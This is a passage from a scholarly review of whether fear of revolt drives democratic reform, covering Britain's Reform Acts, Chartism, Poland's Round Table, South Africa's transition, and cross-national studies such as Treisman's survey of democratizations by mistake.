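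The two readings are also closer than they look. Even if Grey meant that a small reform now would prevent demands for a large one later, he must have had some reason to think that Parliament could not go on refusing those demands. He may have feared violence or expected reformers to keep winning elections, and we cannot tell which from his words. He was also trying to persuade an assembly of landowners, and exaggerating the danger would have helped him. Osborne has shown that the quotation is weaker evidence than Acemoglu and Robinson take it to be, but he has not shown that Grey was unafraid.

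### Riots and the election of 1831

Between August 1830 and the following spring, farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned hayricks, smashed threshing machines and demanded higher wages. Landowners and farmers received threatening letters signed by the fictional Captain Swing. Historians have catalogued 2,818 of these "Swing riots". Most took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, so Aidt and Franck could test whether riots near a constituency changed how it voted.

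They compared the number of riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies with the share of its seats that reformers won in 1831. Reformers here means Whigs and the handful of Radicals who wanted votes for all men. The comparison allowed for earlier election results, patronage, the local rules about who could vote, and the area's population and occupations. Each additional riot was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share.

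On average, that share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the increase to the riots, which seems high. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby. At 0.47 percentage points per riot, they would account for 4.5 points, or about a third of the increase.

This simple comparison could mislead, because riots might have been more common in places that were turning to the Whigs, or away from them, for some other reason. Aidt and Franck therefore also matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none. Reformers did about 14 points better in the constituencies with more than one riot nearby.

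Their third method uses the way the riots spread. The first three took place at Sevenoaks in Kent on 3 August 1830, and others followed along the main roads. Places a long journey from Sevenoaks had fewer riots, and the length of the journey had no obvious connection with local opinion about Parliament. If journey length affected the election only through the riots, the differences in rioting that it explains can be used to estimate the riots' effect. To make this assumption more plausible, Aidt and Franck allowed for each constituency's links with London and other large towns, its access to markets and its type of farming. By this method, each riot added 2.5 points to the reformers' share.

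That figure is hard to accept as it stands. Multiplied by the average number of riots, it comes to 24 points, so that without the riots the reformers' share of the seats would have fallen from 43 percent to about 33 percent. Distance from Sevenoaks is also hard to separate from geography in general. When Aidt and Franck added latitude and longitude to the calculation, distance became too weak a predictor of riots for the usual estimate to be reliable, although a test designed for weak predictors still found an effect.

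The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The riots do not predict how the same constituencies voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835, though they might if riots had simply been more common in places that leaned towards the Whigs. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away made no clear difference, which suggests that people responded to violence they had seen for themselves.

Aidt and Franck think that the riots made revolution seem a real possibility to voters and patrons. On their account, voters and patrons feared that radical leaders might recruit the labourers, and expected a limited reform to satisfy the discontented members of the middle class who might otherwise lead them. Election results cannot confirm that voters reasoned in this way. But the labourers seem unlikely to have won voters over by argument, since most of the rioters were asking for wages and work, and the bill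 would not have given them the vote.

Aidt and Franck conclude that the reformers would not have won their majority in the election without the riots, and that the bill would then almost certainly have failed. But the election was only one of five hurdles the bill had to clear, and the Whig leaders had favoured reform long before the first riot. Aidt and Franck are confident that Parliament would eventually have reformed itself without any riots, though not in 1832.

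### The vote of 22 March 1831

The bill had already passed its first Commons vote, by a majority of one, before that election. In 2019, Aidt and Franck examined this vote in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* and found a different cause.

English MPs opposed the bill by 237 votes to 229, but it passed because Irish and Welsh MPs supported it. Almost all MPs voted with their party, but 37 English Tories voted for the bill and eight English Whigs voted against it. Aidt and Franck examined whether these 45 MPs might have been influenced by violent unrest in the county, peaceful support for reform, or what they personally stood to gain or lose.

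Violence in the countryside made no difference to MPs' support for the bill, although the Swing riots had only just subsided. Many MPs spent the winter in London and had not seen the riots. Violence in towns seemed to matter when Aidt and Franck considered it alone. But when they considered it alongside petitions and peaceful reform meetings, only the petitions and meetings had a clear effect. An MP was more likely to support the bill if his constituents had petitioned for it or if large crowds in his county had gathered to demand it.

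Political advantage also affected MPs' support for the bill. It created 64 new county seats, and many of the new county voters would be tenants whom landowners could influence. MPs who already sat for counties were 27 percentage points more likely to support the bill than other MPs in similar circumstances. Surprisingly, MPs whose own borough seats would be abolished were no more likely than others to oppose it, after Aidt and Franck controlled for party and the other factors.

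They also calculated how many English votes each influence could have changed. If every MP had moved from a constituency at the 25th percentile of urban violence to one at the 75th, the bill would have gained between eight and eleven votes. The same change in the number of petitions would have added ten votes, and in the size of reform meetings, three. If every MP had sat in a county due to gain two seats, 234 of the 466 who voted would have supported the bill. If they had all shared the advantages of the county members, 275 would have.

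The figure for urban violence comes from the calculation that leaves out petitions and meetings, so it probably overstates the effect of violence alone. The vote was so close that the bill would have lost if a single MP had changed sides. Petitions, self-interest and perhaps urban violence could therefore all have been necessary to the result without any of them being sufficient. A defeat might not have ended the matter, since Grey called an election within weeks of winning the vote and could have called one after losing it.

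A more basic difficulty in using the study against Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is that Aidt and Franck measure the threat of revolution by violence that had already happened, and treat peaceful crowds as an expression of opinion. A peaceful crowd can also be a threat. An MP who read that a meeting in Warwickshire in May 1830 had drawn more than 100,000 people might have admired their cause, worried about what they would do if Parliament refused them, or both. The study is good evidence that organised public support moved votes, but it cannot separate the effect of persuasion from that of fear.

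### Reform as a check on the Crown

Both studies look for ordinary people's influence on the elite. Cox and colleagues argue that the Whigs were more worried about the king.

Parliament had controlled military spending since the revolution of 1689, but the Crown still controlled much civil spending. Ministers used this money to buy loyalty with pensions, contracts and jobs that involved no work, and friendly peers controlled many of the small boroughs. The Whigs wanted an independent Parliament that controlled all spending, so they needed voters whom neither the Crown nor a great landlord could dominate. Men with some property of their own seemed suitable, but landlords could put pressure on poor men, which would explain why a reforming government took the vote away from some of them.

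The order in which the Whigs acted supports this account. They brought down Wellington with a motion on the Crown's civil spending, not one on the franchise. In office they first put that spending under Parliament's control, then reformed elections, and then turned to policing. English landowners had refused for over a century to accept a professional police force because they feared that the Crown would use it against them. They still refused after the Gordon riots of 1780, when mobs rioted largely unchecked in London for nearly a week. Once elected bodies controlled the money, landowners had little reason to object, and within a few years every major British town had a police force.

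Cox and colleagues also counted arguments in Hansard. When the bill first came before the Commons, speakers were about ten times as likely to mention the corrupt influence of the Crown and the patrons as to mention revolution or disorder. In newspapers from 1750 to 1830, they found no connection between talk of riots and talk of parliamentary reform. Britain had riots long before it had reform, so riots alone were not enough to produce it.

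The speeches are weaker evidence than they seem, because a politician who fears a crowd has good reason to hide it. Admitting fear would encourage other crowds. The growth of the police is also ambiguous, since an elite that feared the poor might have given the vote to the middle class and hired constables in the same decade.

Riots still matter in this account because they were a burden on landowners. Without a police force, landowners had to keep order themselves, as unpaid magistrates or in volunteer cavalry units, and bear the damage. Spending on the cavalry more than tripled in 1831. Cox and colleagues found that county MPs were more likely to vote against Wellington in November 1830 if their counties had seen more Swing riots. They think these MPs were tired of paying for disorder and did not expect a revolution, because newspapers carried little coverage of the riots before the vote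 and never described them as revolutionary.

Aidt and Franck describe the press of that autumn differently, citing the historian Charles Tilly, who found widespread concern in the London papers about a joint rising of farm labourers and industrial workers. They also quote the king's representative in Kent, who told the government in 1830 that the rioters wanted a revolution. Investors may have been nervous too. Aidt and Franck report Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt's finding that the interest rate on British government bonds rose in the months before the Act and fell as soon as it passed. A long constitutional deadlock could have worried investors as much as a possible revolution, but it is hard to believe that nobody was afraid of revolt.

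The two accounts can be combined. The Whigs' long quarrel with the Crown explains why they had a reform ready, and the disorder of 1830 and 1831 helps explain why they could pass it. But if Cox and colleagues are right about what the riots did, sharing power was partly a way to fund repression, because the propertied middle class would vote for taxes to pay for police. An elite that could keep order without anyone else's money would not have this reason to share power.

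### Chartism and the quiet 1850s

By 1838 working people had their own programme, the People's Charter, which called for a vote for every man, a secret ballot, annual elections and three other reforms. Its supporters, the Chartists, formed the largest political movement Britain had seen. Their petition of 1839 had well over a million signatures, and that of 1842 had more than three million. The Commons refused to hear the petitioners, by 235 votes to 46 in 1839 and 287 to 49 in 1842. In November 1839 several thousand armed men marched on Newport in Wales, where soldiers killed about twenty of them.

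The last great Chartist meeting took place in London in April 1848, weeks after revolutions broke out in Paris, Vienna and Berlin. The government was alarmed enough to send Queen Victoria to the Isle of Wight, put Wellington in charge of the capital's defences and enrol tens of thousands of volunteers as special constables. The meeting ended peacefully and Parliament conceded nothing.

Chartism is strong evidence that mass agitation is not sufficient for reform. A defender of Acemoglu and Robinson can reply that the threat was not credible, since the army was loyal and the Chartists could not have won. This is plausible, but inferring it from the elite's refusal to yield would be circular. Better evidence is that the middle class, which had marched for reform in 1831, volunteered as constables in 1848. The Act of 1832 had given them a share in the political system. It had also prepared the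 way for the new police forces, which made it easier to refuse the next demand for reform. In Boix's terms, the elite now had less to lose from repression than from reform.

Petitions also did much less for the Chartists than they seem to have done for reformers in 1831. Peaceful pressure seems to work best on politicians who already have some reason to listen. The petitions in Aidt and Franck's study came from constituencies with seats in Parliament, often from people an MP had to take seriously at the next election, and they supported a bill the government had proposed. Most Chartists could not vote, and neither party wanted their Charter.

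In the 1850s the economy was growing and Chartism had faded. Russell tried again to extend the vote in 1852, 1854 and 1860, and a Conservative government (the Tories' successors) introduced its own bill in 1859. None of these bills passed, as the theory predicts when an elite is secure, because ministers could not persuade enough of their colleagues. But ministers of both parties had proposed to extend the vote when nobody was forcing them to, which is evidence that even a secure elite sometimes considers sharing power.

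### The dispute over 1867

The attempt at reform that finally succeeded in 1867 began before the unrest that is supposed to explain it. Lord Palmerston, a popular prime minister who disliked reform, died in October 1865. Russell succeeded him, and in March 1866 William Gladstone, who led for the government in the Commons, introduced a bill to give the vote to about 400,000 more men. A banking crisis followed in May. In June the Conservatives joined with rebels from Gladstone's own Liberal party to defeat the bill, and the government resigned. In July the new government locked the gates of Hyde Park against a meeting of the Reform League, which campaigned for votes for all men, and crowds tore down the railings.

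The Conservatives helped to defeat Gladstone's moderate bill in 1866, then took office without a majority and passed a much more radical one in 1867. It roughly doubled the electorate of England and Wales, to about two million. The crisis and the riot might explain the Conservatives' behaviour, but they cannot explain why Gladstone proposed his bill.

In *Before the Socialists* (1965), the historian Royden Harrison credits the agitation for the 1867 Act. He puts most weight on a second confrontation in Hyde Park, on 6 May 1867, when the Reform League announced a meeting and the government banned it. A huge crowd came anyway, the authorities did nothing, and the Home Secretary resigned. On 17 May Benjamin Disraeli, who was managing the Conservative bill, accepted an amendment that opened the vote to several hundred thousand more men. Harrison argues that the workers had become strong enough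 that refusing them was dangerous, but were still moderate enough that they could safely be given the vote.

Gertrude Himmelfarb and Maurice Cowling look for the explanation of the 1867 Act inside Parliament. In a 1966 article, Himmelfarb emphasised the advantage the Conservatives hoped to gain from reform. Cowling argued in his book on the Act that politicians were mainly occupied with one another. Disraeli led a minority that had been out of power for most of twenty years, and he could stay in office only if the Liberals remained divided. He therefore resisted amendments from Gladstone and accepted more radical ones from obscure Liberal MPs. This made it hard for Gladstone to unite his party against the bill, even as it went far beyond anything he had proposed.

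Party rivalry explains this pattern better than fear of the crowd does. If the Conservatives had only wanted to calm the country, they could have revived Gladstone's bill and passed it with his help, but they went much further. Yet the parties had also been rivals in the 1850s without producing any reform. The agitation probably made it harder for Parliament to keep doing nothing, as did Palmerston's death and a growing belief among Liberals that skilled workers deserved the vote.

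Disraeli gave both explanations. The day after he accepted the amendment, he wrote to a colleague that it would "destroy the present agitation and extinguish Gladstone & Co." Historians can't use the method Aidt and Franck applied to 1831 to settle how much each aim mattered to him. As Aidt and Franck note, organised groups encouraged the disturbances of 1867 to influence the government. Protest was therefore probably greatest where reform already had most support, so a comparison between places would confuse the effect of protest with the effect of that support.

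It is also doubtful that the League posed a credible threat of revolt. Its followers damaged a park and humiliated a minister but did not try to seize power, and its leaders were more interested in winning seats in Parliament than in abolishing it. The pressure in 1867 was much weaker than in 1848 but preceded a far larger reform, so the size of a threat is evidently a poor guide to the size of the concession. No party leader could have gained by helping the Chartists, whereas in 1867 both party leaders were looking for a way to win.

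### The counties in 1884

The Act of 1867 gave the vote to working men in the towns but left out most of those in the countryside. In February 1884 Gladstone, the prime minister, introduced a bill to give both groups the same voting rights, and the Commons passed it before any great agitation had begun. The House of Lords refused to accept it unless the government also redrew the constituencies. Large demonstrations followed in the summer and autumn.

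These demonstrations were partly the work of politicians. Aidt and Franck, citing the historian William Hayes, say that Radical and Liberal leaders organised the protests to pressure the Whigs in their own party. The dispute ended in November with a private bargain between Gladstone and Lord Salisbury, the Conservative leader. Salisbury let the bill through in return for new constituencies that he expected to suit his party.

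The threat of revolt seems to have had little to do with the 1884 Act. Popular pressure may have hurried the Lords, but they faced nothing like the riots of 1831 and received something valuable for giving way. The Act brought the United Kingdom's electorate to more than five million, about 60 percent of adult men. The new voters included most of the country's farm labourers, though hardly anyone feared them that year. In 1830, farm labourers had frightened voters into supporting a reform that gave the labourers nothing.

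## Negotiated transitions and the record across countries

The politicians who passed Britain's Reform Acts wrote the terms themselves. In the late twentieth century, many rulers instead bargained with opponents who wanted to replace them, and some agreed to elections they then lost. These talks often came close to failing, which makes it easier to judge what the opposition could have done without a deal. Researchers have also compared hundreds of reforms across the world to find out how often fear of revolt prompted them, and their answers differ widely.

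### How rulers and opponents bargain

The political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter described the usual bargain in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), drawing on southern Europe and Latin America. A regime contains hardliners, who want to keep authoritarian rule, and softliners, who think the regime will eventually need elections to be accepted. The opposition contains moderates, who would settle for limited change, and radicals, who want to sweep the old rulers away. In a negotiated transition, softliners and moderates reach an agreement and then try to hold back the hardliners and radicals.

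The extremists still affect the terms. Softliners can warn that the army will step in if the moderates ask for too much. Moderates can warn that they will lose control of the streets if they get too little, so they have less bargaining power without an angry crowd behind them.

The regime's members give up power in exchange for guarantees about what they most fear losing. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought that the property of business owners and the survival of the armed forces as an institution were almost never open to negotiation. Officials may also ask for an amnesty, reserved seats in parliament or control of certain ministries. Sometimes the parties write these terms into a formal pact, as Venezuela's did at Punto Fijo in 1958. The old rulers then face the commitment problem, because they must trust their successors to keep these terms.

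In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski asked why softliners would start this process. They usually begin by relaxing controls a little, hoping to win the regime new supporters. People then organise far more widely than the softliners intended. The government can crush them, which strengthens the hardliners and may end the softliners' careers, or it can hold real elections. A softliner who wanted to save the regime and foresaw this would leave the controls alone. Przeworski therefore thought somebody must be mistaken. The hardliners may trust a colleague who secretly wants democracy, or the softliners may overestimate their ability to stop people by threatening force.

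Even with guarantees, softliners might do better by staying with the hardliners and making a few small concessions. In Przeworski's account, they prefer democracy only if they have enough support of their own to compete in elections. Confidence about elections, as well as fear of revolt, can therefore lead an elite to share power.

### Poland's Round Table, 1989

Poland's communist government suppressed the trade union Solidarity in December 1981, when the union had about ten million members. General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law, interned Solidarity's leaders and later banned the union. Solidarity survived underground but was too weak to threaten the government. The economy was a more serious problem. Poland had heavy foreign debts, and the government wanted to raise long-subsidised prices. Its economic programme did not win enough support in a 1987 referendum, and price rises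 led to strikes in the spring of 1988 and again in August.

Although these strikes were far smaller than those of 1980, the interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, met Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, on 31 August and offered talks. Wałęsa persuaded the strikers to go back to work. Party hardliners resisted legalising Solidarity until January 1989, when Jaruzelski and several colleagues threatened to resign. Some opposition radicals rejected any deal with communists. The two sides negotiated at the Round Table from 6 February to 5 April.

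If the talks had failed, Solidarity could have called more strikes, though nobody knew how many workers would have joined them. It could not have overthrown a government with a loyal army and police. Its main strength was that the government wanted its help. The political scientist Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, quotes the historian Gregory Domber as writing that the communists hoped to "get opposition support" for painful measures such as higher prices. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the elite shares power to make a promise of future income believable. Poland's government had close to the reverse motive, since it wanted a partner to share the blame for cutting people's incomes.

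Under the agreement, Solidarity became legal again. The communists and their allies kept 65 percent of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house, and the opposition could contest the other 35 percent and all 100 seats in a new Senate. The two houses would together elect a president with wide powers, and the negotiators expected this to be Jaruzelski. On paper, the old elite had kept the government, the presidency, the army and the police.

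In June, Solidarity won every Sejm seat open to it and 99 seats in the Senate. Treisman quotes a high party official who called the result a "shameful rout". The reserved seats did not save the government, because the Party itself held only 173 of the 460 Sejm seats and two small allied parties changed sides. By the end of August, Tadeusz Mazowiecki of Solidarity was prime minister. Jaruzelski became president by a single vote but left office in December 1990. The old elite's less formal protections lasted longer. The new government did not purge the communists, many former officials did well in business, and the Party's successor won the parliamentary election of 1993.

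Treisman counts Poland's transition both as a compromise between deadlocked groups and as an electoral miscalculation. Both descriptions are right, because the communists meant to share power but didn't realise how much they were giving away.

### South Africa, 1990 to 1994

South Africa's opposition had more economic power than Poland's. The white minority's mines, farms and factories depended on black workers, who had been organising since a wave of strikes in 1973 and could join legal unions from 1979. Revolts in the black townships spread from 1984. In 1987 around 300,000 miners stopped work for three weeks. The African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, also had an armed wing, but it was too weak to defeat the army.

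The political scientist Elisabeth Wood explains in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) how people who could not defeat the state changed the interests of business owners. Strikes reduced output and pushed up wages. Unrest made the future harder to predict, so owners put off investing or moved money abroad. Sanctions added to the cost, and in 1985 foreign banks refused to renew their loans to South Africa. Business owners had profited for decades from laws that kept black labour cheap, but many increasingly needed skilled workers and foreign capital. They came to believe they would do better under an elected government that respected property. In September 1985 a group led by the chairman of Anglo American, the country's largest mining company, flew to Zambia to meet the ANC's exiled leaders.

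The cost to business only partly explains the timing. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and legalised the ANC in February 1990, three months after the fall of the Berlin Wall. The collapse of communism in Europe made an ANC government less likely to impose a socialist economy. In Boix's terms, the elite now had less to lose from democracy, at a time when repression was becoming more expensive.

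In 1992 the South African government and the ANC both saw what could happen if negotiations failed. De Klerk wanted arrangements that would let a minority block the majority for a long time, and the talks stalled. The ANC withdrew in June after a massacre in the township of Boipatong, for which it blamed the government. In August it joined the unions in a two-day general strike, in which about four million people stayed at home, by the organisers' count. In September soldiers of Ciskei, a nominally independent black territory, killed 28 people on an ANC march. Later that month, Nelson Mandela and de Klerk signed an agreement that allowed negotiations to resume. Neither side could expect to win, though the ANC could keep making the country poorer and harder to govern and the government could keep using force.

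The interim constitution of 1993 gave every adult the vote and limited the winners' power. For up to five years, any party with 5 percent of the seats in parliament could claim places in the cabinet, and one with 20 percent could name a deputy president. Civil servants kept their pensions, a bill of rights protected property, and people who had committed political crimes could seek amnesty. De Klerk did not get a permanent veto, but he became a deputy president after the election of April 1994. His party left the government two years later. The protection of property mattered more to most white people, and it lasted. The new government had a reason of its own to respect property rights, because it needed white managers and investors. The old elite's de facto power therefore helped make the promise believable.

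Treisman thinks South Africa "very probably" fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a rating he gives to no other case. White leaders may well have feared revolution, and the settlement explicitly included redistribution. But the case does not fit easily with the version published in 2000, in which frequent threats lead to payments rather than the vote. By 1990, there had been serious unrest in most years since 1984, and the government had tried concessions short of the vote, including legalizing unions and spending more on the townships. These concessions failed, partly because the protesters wanted political rights for their own sake.

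Poland's and South Africa's rulers were secure elites when they agreed to talk, since neither expected to fall soon. They worried less about revolution than about the difficulty of governing people who would not work or cooperate. The claim that elites share power mainly under a threat of revolt fits these cases only if "revolt" includes strikes and the refusal to cooperate. In South Africa, this pressure worked because employers depended on black labour.

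### Does unrest come before reform?

Two well-documented transitions cannot show how common such pressure is. Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) traces voting rights worldwide since representative government began. By Treisman's account it covers 348 extensions of the franchise, and these were more frequent after unrest. Przeworski concludes that the poorer classes "fought their way into the representative institutions". Women's suffrage followed a different pattern, with parties extending the vote when they expected to gain from it. The size of the army made no difference, which counts against the theory that rulers extend the vote to get people to fight.

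Przeworski only partly agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson, however. He calls their explanation of why Germany's early male franchise didn't count "ad hoc". He also cites the economic historian Peter Lindert's finding that Bismarck's insurance programmes redistributed very little, which weakens Acemoglu and Robinson's main example of an elite that used transfers to keep the peace.

Unrest is an imperfect measure of threat because the prospect of reform can itself bring people onto the streets. Przeworski's statistical test also mainly covers the years after the First World War, when many European men could already vote. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tried to avoid both problems by looking at revolutions in other countries. A revolution in Paris was unlikely to result from a reform bill in Copenhagen, but it could frighten the Danish king and encourage his opponents.

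In their model, nobody knows how strong the local revolutionaries are, so everyone learns from events abroad. A frightened elite can extend the vote, repress the opposition, or do nothing and risk an uprising. As in Boix's theory, it prefers repression if that costs less than democracy would. Suppose repression costs more, and democracy would take 15 percent of the elite's income, as in the worked example of Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Extending the vote is then worthwhile only if the elite thinks an uprising has at least a 15 percent chance of success. An elite that thinks the chance is lower will do nothing, and will occasionally lose everything to a successful uprising.

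Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 largest for their main results. To qualify, an event had to involve at least two armed groups with substantial popular support, each controlling an important part of the state for a month or more. They left out coups and civil wars. They compared these events with the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries, and with the dates of major reforms in a wider group of about twenty. In some calculations they gave more weight to revolutions in nearby countries or those with a similar language.

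One additional revolution was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with a 75 percent increase in the odds of a major reform. An increase of that size would raise a country's chance of reform from 5 percent in an ordinary year to a little over 8 percent.

Revolutions can spread ideas as well as fear, and the fall of one monarch may deprive another of an ally. Aidt and Jensen allowed for lasting differences between countries, for changes across Europe in each two-year period, and for income, education, war and several other influences. They calculate that any influences they missed would have to be between 2.5 and 5.9 times as strong as those they measured to explain the whole result. The result is therefore hard to dismiss as a coincidence, though it is less clear that fear alone was responsible. Their account of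 Denmark in 1848 does suggest fear. They quote the political scientist Kurt Weyland, who writes that the king "could almost predict the hour" when revolution would reach Copenhagen. The king made hasty concessions to the crowd outside his palace. Their British example is weaker, because it relies on the disputed quotation from Earl Grey.

Researchers who studied individual cases found less support. In an unpublished 2012 paper, David Art examined 16 Western democratizations from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries for evidence that fear of revolution had prompted them. As Treisman reports, Art found significant evidence in two and ambiguous evidence in three. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman studied 78 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2008 and found that about half took place amid distributive conflict, with groups mobilising over who should get what. They did not ask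 whether rulers had chosen democracy to make a promise of redistribution believable.

### Democratization by mistake

Treisman did ask that question, as part of a much larger survey. He checked democratizations since 1800 against five theories in which rulers choose to share power. Because scholars disagree about what counts as democratization, he used eight definitions from existing datasets. One requires a rise of at least six points within three years on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. Another requires free elections, a government that answers to voters or parliament, and voting rights for at least half of all men.

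Together the definitions produced 316 episodes, but 46 of them did not coincide with any democratic reform that Treisman could identify. Chile in 1909 was one of these, as he explains in the *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (2020). Chilean voters had to be able to read, and the country crossed the threshold of half of all men only because literacy had risen. Treisman wrote a summary of each of the remaining 270 episodes, using more than 2,000 sources in all, including histories, newspapers, memoirs and diplomatic cables. He graded how well each theory fitted each episode on a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes".

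To fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a case had to involve people protesting over economic demands and rulers responding by bringing those people into politics. The reform then had to increase redistribution and calm the protesters, and the rich could not cancel it soon afterwards.

Treisman also looked for ten types of mistake, such as provoking people with violence, calling an election the regime could lose, or alienating the army. He defines a mistake as a choice with a lower expected payoff than another available choice, judged by the real probabilities, so a ruler who reasons perfectly from bad information can still make one.

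Treisman's appendix examines Greece in 1974. In November 1973 the ruling officers sent tanks against students at the Athens Polytechnic, and at least 34 people died. A harder-line officer, Dimitrios Ioannidis, then took over. In July 1974 he backed a coup in Cyprus, and when Turkey invaded in response, he ordered his generals to attack Turkey. The generals knew they could not win, so they refused and forced him out, and a civilian government restored democracy. Treisman gives the commitment theory the lowest grade because the officers met protest with repression and never chose reform. He gives the highest grade to two mistakes, provoking Turkey and alienating the army. The attack on the students gets only a "maybe" because its immediate result was a harsher regime.

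The share of cases that fit a theory depends on the definition of democratization, so Treisman reports a range for each. These are the shares that "probably" or "very probably" fit:

| Rulers' reason for democratizing | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To end a long, deadlocked struggle | 12–24% | Colombia, 1956–8 |
| To get people to fight for the regime | 4–8% | Italy, 1912 |
| To win votes for their own party | 3–8% | Luxembourg, 1919 |
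| To make redistribution believable and prevent revolution | 4–6% | South Africa, 1994 |
| To reduce patronage | 1–2% | Ottoman Empire, 1876 |

At least one of the five theories fits 22 to 39 percent of cases. Mistakes contributed to 67 to 85 percent.

By this standard, Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fits only 5 percent of cases on average, and no more than 9 percent under any definition even if every "maybe" counts in its favour. Among democratizations between 1828 and 1926, the period from which they took their main examples, it fits only 6 percent on average.

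The most common mistake was alienating the army or security forces, which contributed to about a quarter of democratizations. Mishandled elections and violence that backfired each contributed to more than a fifth. General Augusto Pinochet of Chile was sure he would win the 1988 plebiscite, and his advisers thought their best defence was to make fraud impossible. He lost, and members of his junta later said that he had asked for a state of emergency and they had refused.

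Sometimes a ruler concedes too little. In February 1848, Adolphe Thiers begged King Louis-Philippe of France to give the vote to another 50,000 or 100,000 men. The king said this was impossible because he would lose his majority, and he was overthrown within days. France is one of the four countries on which Acemoglu and Robinson built their theory, but the men who declared the republic and gave all men the vote were not the old elite. They acted after the revolution, so the reform could not have been an attempt to prevent it.

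Rulers democratized deliberately, without first making a clear mistake, in 23 percent of cases on average. In about two-thirds of these, none of the five theories applied, and rulers acted because of foreign occupation, international pressure or something else. Treisman's findings also count against the idea that elites often give up power out of any kind of calculated self-interest.

Treisman's definition of a mistake is broad, however. Someone who knows how a regime ended can nearly always think of a better choice its ruler could have made. Treisman found that rulers fell despite making no clear mistake in only 3 percent of cases, which seems low. But he did not count a ruler's failure to act differently as a mistake if doing so would have required much of the earlier history to be different. A research assistant who graded 14 episodes without seeing his results agreed with him on all 12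 that he had attributed to mistakes. About two-thirds of the rulers who made mistakes made at least two, so critics could reject many of his examples without changing the overall result.

A more serious limitation is that Treisman studied only regimes that democratized. Dictators who stay in power also quarrel with their generals and misjudge crowds. Without knowing how often they make such mistakes, nobody can say how much these raise the chance of democracy, and Treisman makes no general claim about their effect.

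Some of the mistakes Treisman lists also depend on a threat. A ruler who shoots protesters and enrages the country has made a mistake, but he loses power only because an angry population can act against him. In Aidt and Jensen's model, a sensible elite with poor information sometimes gambles on doing nothing and loses, which Treisman might count as a mistake. The two explanations, threats and mistakes, therefore partly overlap. Other mistakes, such as choosing the wrong heir, need no popular threat. Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor to preserve the Spanish dictatorship, but the new king helped to dismantle it.

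### Why the studies disagree

Studies that found strong support for the threat of revolt mainly examined timing. By this standard Treisman's evidence also supports the theory, since historians mention popular mobilization before 75 to 84 percent of the democratizations he studied. The share that fits the theory falls to 4 to 6 percent when he also considers who made the reform, what the protesters wanted and what happened afterwards. In some cases the crowd overthrew the rulers, and their successors introduced democracy. In others the protests had nothing to do with income. Armenia's leader fell in 1998 in a dispute over Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory Armenia contested with Azerbaijan. Some elites overthrew left-wing dictators and introduced democracy to reduce redistribution.

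Some of the disagreement also comes from the difference between average effects and individual cases. If a revolution abroad raises the chance of reform from 5 percent to a little over 8, about three in five of the reforms that follow a single revolution would have happened anyway. Aidt and Jensen can therefore be right about Europe as a whole, even though Art looks at reforms one by one and finds little sign of fear. Art may also have missed fear that politicians hid.

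The studies count different events as well. Aidt and Jensen looked for any reform that gave the vote to a new social group, because they expected frightened elites to concede as little as they could. Treisman looked for large changes of regime. The British reform of 1867, for example, meets none of his eight definitions. If threats mostly produce small concessions, they will explain more of the history of the franchise than of the history of democracy. Przeworski notes in a paper on the secret ballot that elites could also limit the effect of a wider franchise with indirect elections or with public voting, which let landlords and employers see how people voted.

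Studies of timing cannot show that Acemoglu and Robinson are right to claim that elites extended the vote to make a promise binding. Aidt and Jensen deliberately leave transfers out of their model, and say that the choice between money and votes does not matter for their test. Their results fit a theory in which frightened elites concede whatever the crowd demands, with no commitment problem.

Treisman's low figure has the opposite weakness, because his conditions are demanding. Rulers might extend the vote to make a promise believable, but the new voters might not use it to raise taxes, or a divided parliament might block them. Such a case would fail his test even though fear and commitment caused the reform. He is also sometimes lenient. He counts the British reform of 1884 as a probable fit because rural demonstrations alarmed the more nervous members of Parliament, although party leaders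 settled it by a bargain that had little to do with fear of revolt. His figure of 4 to 6 percent is best read as the share of cases with visible evidence for the whole theory, so the share in which fear played some part must be higher.

Dower and colleagues' study of the Russian zemstvo comes closest to testing both parts of the theory on the same reform. It supported the prediction about frequent unrest but not the one about commitment. Like Treisman's survey, it is evidence that threats affect how much power elites share, and that elites often share power for reasons other than a wish to bind themselves.

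Extending the vote may also contribute to later unrest. Degrave, Lopez-Peceño and Rozenas (2024), in *Peasants into Citizens*, argue that the right to vote makes ordinary people more political and better able to mobilise. They test this with French local elections under Louis-Philippe, in which the share of men who could vote differed sharply between some places. If they are right, a small concession can strengthen the next threat, and an earlier reform may have caused some of the unrest that precedes a large one.

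Most of this evidence supports the weaker claim that threats often help to cause reform. Whether reform requires a threat depends on the cases with no apparent threat of revolt. For 16 to 25 percent of the democratizations that Treisman studied, historians mention no popular mobilization beforehand. Some of those rulers had lost a war, been overthrown by their own officers or come under foreign pressure, so they were not secure, but others may have faced no threat from anyone.

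## Reforms granted when no revolt was feared

Some elites seem to have shared power with people who could not revolt. Men in many countries gave women the vote without expecting them to take up arms. Ruling parties in Taiwan and South Korea agreed to free elections while they still controlled strong armies and police forces, and a king of Bhutan insisted on elections that many of his subjects did not want. These cases count against the historical premise that reform requires a threat of revolt, but only if the elites could safely have refused. In several cases, it is not clear that they could.

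### Votes for women

Most British women over 30 gained the vote in February 1918, and all women over 21 gained it in 1928. Acemoglu and Robinson, who misdate the first reform to 1919, attribute both mostly to changing values. But in a footnote they quote Emmeline Pankhurst, who led the militant suffragettes and argued that "Parliament never grants reform unless it is terrorised".

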